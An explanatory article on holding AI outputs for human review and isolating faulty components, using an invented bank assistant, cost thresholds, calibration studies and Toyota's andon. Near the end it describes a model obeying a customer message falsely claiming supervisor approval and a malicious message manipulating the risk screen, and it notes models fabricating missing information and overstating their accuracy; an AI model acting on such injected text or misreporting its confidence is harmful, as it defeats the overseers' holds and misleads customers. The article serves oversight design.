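# Stopping suspect AI outputs before they reach customers and isolating the faulty component

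## What it means to stop one output and isolate one component

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, screen payments and issue refunds, and some of their outputs are wrong. A company can limit the damage in two ways while keeping the service open. It can stop an output, which means that a person checks a reply or a payment before it takes effect and holds it back. This protects the customer whom that output would have affected. It can also isolate a component, which means that a team removes the part that caused the error and keeps the rest of the service running. This prevents more errors of the same kind.

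The person has to be able to stop an output at the decision point, the last step before it takes effect for a customer. Examples are the step just before an emailed reply is sent or a refund leaves the bank. A component is any part of the system that a team can switch off or replace separately, such as a model version, a document index, a tool or a prompt (the standing instructions to a model).

In Indusface's *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control* (2026), Ashish Tandon, the security company's founder and chief executive, says the company keeps a person at the decision point of every critical process. That person can stop a suspect output before it reaches a customer, and teams can then isolate the affected component without dismantling the whole function. Tandon also wants the important controls to sit outside the model, such as in the network or the identity system, where the model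 cannot influence them.

Indusface sells protection for AI applications and published this account of itself on its own website. The article describes the design clearly, but it contains no count of stopped outputs, no case of an isolated component and no list of the processes that Indusface considers critical. Tandon's statement is not evidence of whether the design works.

### A bank's reply assistant

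The example here is an invented bank whose AI assistant drafts replies to customers' messages. Every figure for the bank is an assumption.

A message passes through six components. A message classifier sorts it by subject, and a document retriever looks up the bank's texts on that subject, such as the current table of fees. A drafting model writes a reply from those texts. A rule checker checks the draft against fixed rules, such as a ban on promising loans. If the reply grants a refund, a refund tool pays it. A sender then delivers the reply.

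| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replies drafted per day | 10,000 | assumed |
| Share that is wrong in a way that harms the customer | 2% | assumed |
| Wrong replies per day | 200 | follows from the two above |
| Time for one review | 4 minutes | assumed |
| A reviewer's working day | 10 hours | assumed |
| Reviews per reviewer per day | 150 | follows from the two above |
| Detection rate | 60% | assumed |

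The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they stop or correct. It excludes wrong outputs that reviewers never see. A false stop is a correct output that reviewers hold or reject.

Now suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong replies occur because the bank has changed its overdraft fee but the document index still contains the old fee table. If reviewers read every reply, leaving aside the cost, they stop 60 of these 100 and the other 40 reach customers. The same thing happens each day while the index is out of date, so after five days the reviewers have stopped the error 300 times and missed it 200 times. Correcting the index prevents the error for every customer, including those whose replies the reviewers would have missed.

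A team that can isolate a faulty component but cannot stop outputs will let errors through until it finds the fault. If replies go out evenly over ten hours, the old fee table produces ten wrong replies an hour, and 30 reach customers if the team needs three hours to trace the fault. If reviewers read every reply during that time, the number falls to 12. The reviewers also shorten the search, because sixty rejected replies that all quote the same fee point fairly directly to the index. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a similar process in medicine, in which a radiologist overrides particular outputs of a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern to people who can change the system, such as developers.

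The other 100 wrong replies may have no common cause. The drafting model misreads a sentence in one message and confuses two savings accounts in another. Switching the model off would prevent these errors, but it would also stop thousands of correct drafts. A better model might make fewer errors, but of the two powers, only stopping individual replies helps that day.

### Waiting for approval or watching

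Holding an output means keeping it from taking effect until someone decides whether to accept it. An output may be held even if it looks right. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) ran a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing in 17 units of work, with the acceptance rules fixed beforehand. Some computed stresses looked favourable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough, so the procedure withheld a pass and referred those criteria to an engineer for judgement. Tan's general rule is to declare, for every unit of work, what happens to an output that does not qualify, so that none is accepted by default.

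What happens by default also distinguishes a human in the loop, who must approve each output before it goes out, from a human on the loop, who watches outputs go out and can intervene. People often confuse the two. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes them by cause and effect: the person is in the loop if the output cannot take effect without their endorsement, however routine the sign-off has become, and on the loop if it takes effect unless they step in. At the bank, drafts would pile up while an in-the-loop reviewer was at lunch, but they would still go out if the reviewer were on the loop.

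Tandon's statement that a human can stop a suspect output fits both arrangements, which differ greatly in cost and protection. A bank can also combine them by holding a reply for approval only if its estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. The other replies go out immediately, perhaps while someone monitors them.

Knowing that a person is involved somewhere in the process therefore tells us little about how much control they have. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that people who approve a plan, confirm a transaction or inspect the finished result see different information and work under different time pressure. It adds that if an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified. The bank would make this mistake if it put its only review between the refund tool and the sender, because the reviewer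 could still stop the email but the money would be gone. It needs one decision point before the refund tool and another before the sender.

Approval doesn't prove that an output is correct either, as Tan notes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts as well as novices.

### Turning off a part

A full shutdown stops the sound outputs along with the faulty ones. Indusface gives the example of a bank whose model for flagging suspicious transactions is unreliable. Turning the model off stops it from blocking legitimate customers, but also removes a working defence against fraud unless the bank has a fallback, meaning a prepared way to do the work while a component is off. The fallback could be an older model, fixed rules or human review.

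Two kinds of control can turn off an AI system or part of it. A kill switch is set up in advance and lets a person do this at once. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India now expects financial firms to have controls for suspending or deactivating AI systems. A circuit breaker is software that automatically stops calls to a component once its failures pass a set limit. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* instead distinguishes controls by how much they stop: a hard stop terminates the entire agent, while a circuit breaker can stop only the malfunctioning part. Who or what triggers a control and how much it turns off are separate choices. For example, the bank could have a kill switch for the refund tool alone, which would let it keep answering messages while staff paid refunds by hand.

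Isolation can also mean blocking one kind of use. Until the bank has a correct fee table in the index, it can send every question about overdrafts to its staff and let the assistant answer the rest. A rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version known to work, would not help here because the earlier index also holds the old fee. A rollback would help if last night's update to the drafting model had caused the problem.

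### How far a stop spreads at Toyota

Car makers worked on stopping a single output and isolating a single component long before language models existed. Toyota calls its principle jidoka, or "automation with a human touch". A machine stops by itself when it detects an abnormality, or the operator stops the line with a cord, so that defective products do not leave the line and the cause does not recur.

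When a Toyota worker notices a problem and pulls a rope, a numbered lamp lights up and a supervisor hurries over, while the line runs on to a fixed position at the end of one complete job, according to the company's own description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). If the two solve the problem by then, the line never stops, as Toyota UK's *Andon* confirms in a reply to a reader. The popular belief that any worker can halt the entire factory is therefore wrong about the halt, as well as its extent. The worker and supervisor have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* explains that stopping at an arbitrary moment would interrupt every other worker in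 the middle of a task and could cause new assembly errors.

The second error concerns how far a stop reaches. Toyota divides its lines into segments with small stocks of cars between them, so when one segment stops, its neighbours can keep working for a while. AllAboutLean's *Evolution of Toyota Assembly Line Layout* describes eight segments at the Motomachi plant in 2014. A stop there involved about fourteen workers, and only problems longer than four or five work cycles reached other segments. With the observed cycle time of 2 minutes 20 seconds, that is between nine and twelve minutes, which fits the buffer limit of about ten minutes given by Liker and Meier. The buffers don't fully contain every stop. In the MIT teaching case *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, Flinchbaugh uses segments of 33 workstations with room for 15 cars between them, and still accepts that the downstream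 segment will run out of cars 8% of the time.

Toyota's Miyata plant went further. It divided its line into 11 segments of about 20 people each, and each group passed its work on only after verifying the quality. In AI terms, this puts the group "in the loop", whereas a worker who can pull a rope to stop the line is "on the loop". Toyota's *Building Plants in Kyushu, Hokkaido, and Tohoku* reports that the new line had nearly 80% fewer defects and 10% higher productivity than conventional long lines. These are the company's own figures. They cannot show how much the quality checks contributed, because the plant changed its layout, grouping and responsibilities at the same time.

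AllAboutLean reports that workers on a long line hesitated to stop it because they felt guilty about interrupting so many colleagues, and that this was a major reason for splitting the line into short segments. Better isolation made workers more willing to stop the line. Similarly, a reviewer at the bank would probably hesitate if the only remedy for a repeated error were to shut down the whole assistant. Equipment alone does not make people willing to stop, however. Lean Blog recalls a 2007 BBC story in which workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant with similar cords pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed a long history of mistrust between workers and managers.

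### Faults that set off no alarm

A faulty AI component may give no sign of its fault, whereas a worker on an assembly line can often see or feel that a part does not fit. In silent degradation, the system stays online and looks healthy while its outputs get worse. Ordinary monitoring is poorly suited to finding this kind of fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classes 53% of verifiable public incidents as silent, explains that the usual measures (error rates, response times and availability) track whether a response came, regardless of its quality.

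*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to language models, describes how a faulty answer can pass monitoring. An intermediate server drops an important message from the conversation before it reaches the model. The model answers anyway and makes up the missing information. The answer arrives on time, in the right format and with a success code, so the monitoring system records a success.

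Sometimes a fault produces output that looks like good work. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents from eight weeks of a running AI agent system. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The language model treated the error text as source material and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). The system then sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest. The paper calls this pattern "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than an ordinary hidden fault, because the human observer gets a false signal where there might have been none.

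The bank's old fee table would behave the same way. The retriever finds a genuine bank document, the drafting model quotes it accurately, and the rule checker finds no forbidden promise. No technical error occurs, so a circuit breaker that counts technical errors does not trip. The reviewer is the first person who could notice the mistake, and only if they know the new fee.

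## Choosing where a person decides and which outputs are held

A reviewer who knows the new overdraft fee can catch the old one only in replies they see. The bank therefore has to choose at which steps a person can intervene, and then which of the 10,000 daily replies that person reads.

### Mapping the process

A team can find the decision points by following one message from arrival to reply. After each step, the team asks what has changed outside the bank and what it would take to undo that change.

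| Step | What has changed afterwards | How the bank can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | The message has a subject label | Relabel it |
| Document retriever | The draft has its source texts | Search again |
| Drafting model | A draft exists inside the bank | Rewrite or delete it |
| Rule checker | The draft has passed or failed | Check it again |
| Refund tool | Money has left the bank | Ask the customer to pay it back |
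| Sender | The customer has the reply and may act on it | Send a correction |

Errors become expensive to undo at the refund tool, which is why the bank needs decision points before that step and before the sender.

The map should show everything a component has permission to do, which may be more than it usually does. Suppose the classifier is also allowed to close messages it labels as spam. If it closes a report of a stolen card by mistake, a reviewer has no reply to stop, and the thief can keep using the card while the customer waits. Closing a message would therefore also be a decision point, even though nothing leaves the bank.

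Whether a person should decide on an action depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how hard it would be to undo. The bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but a customer whose account it froze by mistake may already have missed a rent payment. A reply with the wrong branch opening hours can't be unsent but does little harm. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore sort actions by both reversibility and impact. In their design, fixed rules first block the actions that are never acceptable, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. Low-risk actions skip review because people who get too many approval requests start to click "approve" by reflex. Huang and Zhou support the design with four worked cases, including bank lending and hospital triage, but do not measure how well it works.

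### Four places for the person

The bank could require a person to approve every output before it is sent. This gives the most protection, but it requires 10,000 reviews a day and makes every customer wait. It suits work with few outputs, high stakes and enough time for review. In Huang and Zhou's lending case, a credit officer has four hours for one business loan and makes the final decision. In their triage case, a nurse has 60 seconds per patient, which is enough time for only the simplest chain of checks.

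Requiring approval only before irreversible actions takes much less reviewer time. Assuming 300 of the bank's replies grant a refund, two reviewers can check them all. But a wrong sentence can also lead to something irreversible. A customer who relies on the old overdraft fee may turn down a cheaper loan elsewhere, and the reply that quoted the fee would not have needed approval because it didn't use the refund tool.

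A delayed send holds each reply in a queue, where a person can cancel it before it goes out. With 1,000 replies an hour and a ten-minute delay, about 167 replies are waiting at any time, and one reviewer can read only two or three of them before they are sent. The delay is more useful once someone has found a pattern. A reviewer who discovers the old fee table can cancel all waiting replies that quote it, and with a one-hour delay, about ten wrong replies would still be in the queue. The reviewer is on the loop, so every reply goes out if nobody is watching.

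Sampling after release doesn't delay replies or stop wrong ones from reaching customers. The bank reads some replies after customers have received them, writes to the customers who were misinformed, and learns how often the assistant is wrong. This may be enough where a correction repairs most of the harm, but it is a poor way to guard payments.

These placements combine well. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around AI agents, describes a common mixture in which the agent works alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask a person. The bank could likewise require human approval for every refund, hold suspicious replies and sample the rest, but it would need to define "suspicious".

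### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong and L the loss if a wrong output takes effect. A review costs c in working time and w in delay, and d is the detection rate. Sending the output without review has an expected cost of

p·L

Reviewing it first costs c + w for certain, and the loss still occurs if the output is wrong and the reviewer misses it:

c + w + p·(1 − d)·L

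Review is the cheaper choice when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both leaves the rule

p·d·L > c + w

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by d·L gives the threshold (c + w) / (d·L), and the bank should hold an output when p is above it.

Suppose an error costs $200, a review costs $3 (four minutes at $45 an hour) and catches 60% of errors, and delay costs nothing. A review is then worthwhile only if the reply's chance of being wrong is above 3 / (0.6 × 200), or 2.5%. The average reply has a 2% chance of being wrong, so a $3 review prevents an average loss of $2.40. Reviewing every reply would lose the bank $6,000 a day.

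The derivation treats a correct output as harmless to review, but reviewers sometimes stop one. If they stop a share f of the correct outputs they read, and each false stop costs F, the rule becomes

p·d·L > c + w + (1 − p)·f·F

If we also assume that f is 5% and F is $20, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. False stops add the most cost under full review, because nearly all the replies that reviewers read are correct. Reviewers would stop 490 good replies a day, which would cost $9,800.

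Irreversible actions also deserve their own decision point under this formula, because L should include only the loss that holding the output can prevent. If the bank would correct most wrong replies the next day anyway, and holding them prevented only $50 of the $200 loss, the threshold would be 10%. If a wrong refund permanently loses $2,000, the threshold is 0.25%, and the bank should hold every refund if the error rate is anywhere near the average.

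L is the least certain of these numbers, and a company has a motive to set it low. A customer who pays an unexpected fee has lost money even if they never complain or leave the bank. A bank that counts only its own lost business will leave out that harm and release more errors than it should.

### Selective and full review

An average error rate doesn't show which replies are worth reviewing. Suppose the bank has software, called a screen, that estimates the risk of each reply, and it flags 1,000 replies containing 140 of the 200 errors. The chance of an error in a flagged reply is 14%, so a $3 review of one prevents $16.80 of loss on average. Among the other 9,000 replies, the chance is 0.67%, and a review prevents an average of 80 cents. The table does not account for false stops, and all its figures are calculated from the assumptions.

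| Per day | No review | Flagged replies only | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors stopped | 0 | 84 | 120 |
| Errors that reach customers | 200 | 116 | 80 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Loss prevented | $0 | $16,800 | $24,000 |
| Net gain | $0 | $13,800 | −$6,000 |

Full review stops 36 more errors than selective review, but it takes 9,000 more reviews and costs $27,000 more, or $750 for each extra error stopped. If an error costs more than $750, the bank should review every output, however good its screen is. If an error costs less, selective review is the better use of money, though 116 errors a day still reach customers, including 60 that no reviewer saw.

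The 14% is an average across the list. The thousandth reply is less suspicious than the first, and its risk may well be below 2.5%. If the screen scores each reply, the bank can end the list where the risk falls to the threshold instead of at a round number.

A confidence cutoff set at a round number can send people far more cases than they need to review. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for classifying surface defects in industrial products, people had to review every case with a confidence score below 0.90. This sent them 237 of the 270 test cases (88%), of which only two were errors. Both errors scored below 0.60, as did only 12 other cases, so a cutoff of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. Two errors are far too few to establish that 0.60 is the right cutoff, but 0.90 did little to narrow down which cases needed review.

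When a fixed number of reviewers can't read every reply above the threshold, the bank should rank replies by the loss prevented per dollar of review, p·d·L / (c + w), and read from the top. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same ranking. It defined review value as an answer's estimated risk, multiplied by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divided by the cost of review. The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With capacity for 144 reviews, ranking by review value and ranking by risk alone selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of those selected by review value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk.

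Despite the improvement, the review-value ranking left more error, weighted by severity, than the simple risk ranking did. It favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, and left unread every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues also don't count the benefit of stopping an answer that the reviewer cannot correct. That benefit should count at the bank, where a reviewer can reject such a draft and have a colleague answer by hand.

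### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The bank's rule is a variant of one that Chow worked out for pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, in which a classifier may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets the penalty for an error to 1 and the penalty for rejecting to c. The classifier should then reject whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general form, which compares the expected loss of an output with the penalty for rejecting it and so allows some errors to be worse than others.

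The bank's rule is the same as Chow's if reviewers catch every error and delay costs nothing. The threshold is then $3 / $200, or 1.5%. It rises to 2.5% when reviewers are fallible, because the bank also pays for reviews that miss errors.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case is on, not its exact probability. The bank's screen should hold a reply whether its risk is 10% or 30%, so it need not distinguish the two. It must still distinguish 1% from 4%, which is hard because both replies are almost certainly fine.

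The threshold should change when costs change. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system badly built if nobody can adjust it when the stakes rise. If a new law tripled the bank's loss from a wrong statement about fees, the threshold for replies that mention fees would fall from 2.5% to 0.83%.

Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the rejected case. In "learning to defer", developers train a model both to answer and to hand cases to a person, using past cases that record what the person decided. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds a "defer" output alongside the possible answers and trains the model to score it higher on cases the person got right. The system hands over a case when "defer" scores at least as high as every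 answer. With ideal training, this happens exactly when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

The bank should therefore vary d from reply to reply. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong refund amounts but only 10% of outdated fees, because nobody has told them that the fee changed. The threshold is then 1.7% for refund amounts and 15% for fees. Under the formula, the bank should hold fewer replies of the kind that reviewers judge badly. That would make no sense as a permanent policy, and giving reviewers the new fee table is a better remedy, but until they have it, their time is better spent on refunds.

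A reviewer's reliability also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients was 11 percentage points lower in the late morning than in the early morning. They built a system that uses recent outcomes to estimate the expert's current reliability and adjusts which cases it hands over. It was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer in their tests, though the experts were simulated. The method also requires prompt feedback on whether the reviewer was right, which the bank would struggle to supply because that may emerge only from a complaint weeks later.

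### Can a model estimate its own errors?

All of this requires a usable estimate of p. The easiest way to get one is from the language model itself, using either the probabilities it assigns to the words it produces or the confidence it states when asked.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes calibration from ranking, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

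A score can be well calibrated without ranking replies at all. A drafting model that attached 98% confidence to every reply would be perfectly calibrated at the bank, where 2% are wrong, but useless for choosing which replies to read. Ranking seems the more useful property for a screen, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it the less useful one in deployment. The bank can repair poor calibration, but no similar procedure can help a score that doesn't rank. To repair calibration, the bank takes a few hundred replies from each band of scores, has people check them carefully and uses the share that is wrong as p for that band.

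Measured ranking performance varies widely. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study, reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. AUROC did not rise steadily with capability, since the older GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.873 and the larger GPT-4.1 mini only 0.786. The screen assumed for the bank has an AUROC of about 0.91, near the top of this range, if the scores of right and wrong replies follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.644, the 1,000 most suspicious replies would contain about 44 errors instead of 140. Reviewing them would still be worthwhile, with a return of $5.28 per $3 review, but it would stop only 26 errors a day.

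Developers can also train a separate predictor of errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. The predictor combines the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence and signs that the evidence or the policy was unclear. On English texts, it raised the AUROC for GPT-4o mini from 0.84 to 0.93, but the gain for GPT-4o was negligible. On videos in twelve languages, it was worse than the raw probabilities at ranking some models' errors.

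The savings that Bachar and colleagues report are too high. With GPT-4o mini, reviewing nothing cost $127, selecting cases by raw probability cost $138, and using the trained predictor cost $38. The test set had 150 errors, so each error cost about $0.85, and each review cost 64% of that. The predictor's 148 reviews alone therefore cost about $80. The reported $38 is too low because the cost formula credits each caught error twice, by leaving out its loss and then subtracting it. If each caught error is credited once, the predictor costs roughly $120, barely less than no review. Even a perfect screen would have cost $81, because reviews were so expensive relative to errors. At the bank, a review costs 1.5% as much as an error, so a screen could save far more.

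Models are not calibrated well enough for the bank's threshold. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared ten models on classifying 56 comments for moderation. The average gap between confidence and actual frequency was 5 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GPT-5.6-sol, and 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample is tiny, but even a 5-point gap is twice the 2.5% threshold the bank has to use.

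DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant overestimate of a model's accuracy shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the bank's screen overestimates accuracy by two points, it will hold replies only above a risk of 4.5% instead of 2.5%. The researchers also tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases to a person. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors, as with GPT-5 mini, whose average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but whose estimates for particular conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 too high.

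The same experiments show that a model can easily apply the rule but has difficulty estimating p, the probability of being right. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, a small model made nearly perfect decisions about when to escalate, as long as the prompt contained p. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed p from the prompt, the model made up a value, and the share of correct decisions dropped to about 84%.

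Better models give more reliable confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by its squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.188, the score for guessing at random and stating a confidence to match. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was a recent release. A company that picks a small, cheap model for a high-volume service should therefore be especially suspicious of its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when simply asked for a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Training can change this. In *LLMs Should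 Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), almost all of a model's errors came with high confidence before calibration training, and most came with low confidence afterwards.

Nearly all these tests use questions with one correct answer. A correct reply to a bank customer can be worded in many ways, and a reply can also be wrong in only one clause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call confidence in such free text an open research problem. They also found no calibration figures in the published reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bank therefore has to measure calibration on its own replies.

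### A second model as the judge

A model can be confident in a wrong answer and will often repeat it when asked again, but a different model may not make the same mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how low a probability it assigns to the wording. In 14 of 15 comparisons on school mathematics problems, this measure was better than the first model's own uncertainty for choosing which questions to pass to a stronger model. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that disagreement between models can help catch errors that asking the same model again would miss. Among answers that a model repeats consistently, other models disagree more with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

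A judge model's own confidence also needs checking. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted the errors in verdicts that judge models gave with at least 90% confidence. A judge called JEV got 2.1% of these verdicts wrong on one benchmark and 6.5% on a harder one, while GPT-4.1 mini got 4.0% and 14.3% wrong. At the same confidence, a judge's error rate can therefore be close to the bank's threshold on one kind of material and far above it on another.

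Neither kind of score would reliably catch the old overdraft fee, because the drafting model quotes its source accurately and a second model reading the same table will confirm the quote. Qian proves more generally that any detector must let a safe case and a dangerous one through at the same rate if they look identical in the limited information it receives. The detector therefore needs information that the faulty component lacks. For the bank, a simple program that compares each quoted fee with the accounting system, or checks the date of the source document, would be more useful than a second language model reading the same index.

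### Checking the replies that nobody flagged

Reviewers must read a random sample of unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones, because the bank can't otherwise tell how many errors the screen misses. Stopping 84 errors a day among the flagged replies doesn't show that the screen works well, since the other 9,000 replies could contain 60 errors or 600. Complaints are no substitute for the sample, because a customer who is quoted the old fee has no way of knowing that it is wrong.

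Suppose the bank samples 300 unflagged replies a day. On average they contain two errors and reviewers find 1.2 of them, which is too few to estimate the error rate for any single day. Over 20 days, reviewers read 6,000 replies and find about 24 errors. Since they detect 60% of errors, the estimated total is 40, or 0.67% of replies. By chance, they could have found anywhere from about 14 to 34 errors, so the true share probably lies between 0.4% and 0.9%. Even 0.9% is well below 2.5%, so the bank can be fairly comfortable not holding these replies.

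The sample also gives warning when the screen gets worse. If an update made the screen miss another 100 errors a day, reviewers would find about 16 errors in five days of sampling instead of six. Each review costs $3 and prevents 80 cents of loss, so the review rule alone would not justify it. The bank spends the difference, about $660 a day, to learn whether its estimate of p is still accurate. If the detection rate is a guess, some of the sample should go to a more thorough second reader, because a reviewer who misses errors in flagged replies will also miss them in the sample.

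*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes a procedure for choosing the threshold. The team chooses it using one set of checked cases, within the limits of its review capacity, and then tests it on another set it has not used. If no threshold meets the requirements, the system is not fit to release outputs by itself. The team may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The number of checked cases also matters. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compares two rules for setting the threshold, one of which adds a safety margin for chance. Under that rule, the median share of cases that had to go to a stronger model fell from 32% to 13% when the number of labelled cases rose from 96 to 384. A team that wants such a margin can therefore avoid many later reviews by labelling a few hundred more cases once.

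One threshold may not suit all customers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested models on exam questions in English and in African languages. Stated confidence and word probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but both were far off in the African languages, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 56 and 43 percentage points respectively. A bank that set its threshold using English replies would release many more errors to customers who write in those languages. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The bank could set one for each language, but it would need enough checked replies in each. If 2% of its customers write in Swahili, a random sample of 300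 replies would contain only about six of theirs, so the bank would have to sample that group separately.

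## How an output is held, released or rejected

With a threshold, the bank knows which replies to hold. It now needs software that holds them until someone decides whether to release them, even if a program crashes, the reviewer goes home or the model tries to send them anyway.

### The life of a held reply

Suppose a customer complains about an overdraft fee. The assistant proposes a $35 refund and drafts a reply announcing it. (The case is invented, like all the bank's figures.) The proposal can then pass through these states:

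| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has drafted the reply and requested the refund | Held, or released if no rule requires review |
| Held | The software has stored both and stopped | In review, or expired |
| In review | One reviewer has claimed the case, so nobody else can decide it | Released, corrected, rejected or escalated |
| Released | The refund tool pays and the sender delivers | Only a correction afterwards |
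| Corrected | The reviewer has changed the text or the amount | Held again as a new version |
| Rejected | The draft will never go out | A colleague answers by hand |
| Escalated | The reviewer has passed the case to someone with more knowledge or authority | In review again |
| Expired | Nobody has decided in time | Whatever default the bank has chosen |

Current approval software works in much the same way. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, a guide from the software company Temporal, uses six states: pending, approved, rejected, changes requested, escalated and timed out.

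A refund held for approval has not started, so there is nothing to undo if it is rejected. In OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, the program records a request for approval instead of running the tool. It saves its state and continues the same run from that point after a person decides.

The reviewer needs to see everything that belongs to the case. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, without the reasons, sources or likely consequences. Reviewers also need to see related actions together. In 2018, a stock exchange rejected two matching orders from Citigroup's London broker, one to buy and one to sell the same 3.5 million shares, because both were too large. The monitoring desk saw only the purchase, split it in two and sent the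 first part back to the exchange. It noticed the rejected sale after the auction had closed. The mistake cost $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks and investment firms. If the bank's reviewers see the refund and the reply separately, one of them may reject the payment while another approves the email announcing it.

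LangChain, a software library for building AI agents, lets a reviewer approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback or respond in place of the tool. The last option is meant for tools that ask a person a question. Using it to refuse an action is dangerous because the model receives the response as a successful result. If a reviewer responds to a refund request with "not this customer", the assistant could treat the refund tool as having run.

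A reviewer who corrects an output can introduce new errors, so the rule checker should check the corrected version too. If the reviewer has raised a refund from $35 to $350, someone else should approve the payment.

### A hold the model cannot bypass

An instruction in the prompt to "ask a person before paying a refund" does not reliably hold the refund, because the model may misread it or act on a customer's message claiming that a supervisor has already agreed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) therefore requires every control to work even if an attacker fully controls the model. Each action must pass through a separate channel that checks and logs it. The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements of how well it works.

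*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar arrangement on a commercial platform for managing chains of stores. The model can only propose an action. A separate program, the gateway, is the only route to the outside world, and it checks the format, permissions, scope and risk of each request. If the risk is medium or high, the gateway stops and waits for a person to decide. At the bank, this means only the gateway has the passwords for the refund system and the mail server, and reviewers send their decisions to the gateway, not to the model.

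Pan and Hou call bypassing the gateway "architecturally impossible", yet they also report a 0.5% rate of errors from risky actions that ran without review. Both can be true because the gateway holds only actions that its rules classify as risky, so a risky refund that the rules classify as harmless runs without review.

The choice of what to hold therefore needs protection too. AWS advises against letting a language model make that choice if it has read the same untrusted text as the assistant, since a malicious message could manipulate both. The final decision should follow fixed rules. The bank's screen may add replies to the review list, but it shouldn't be able to remove a refund that a rule has put there.

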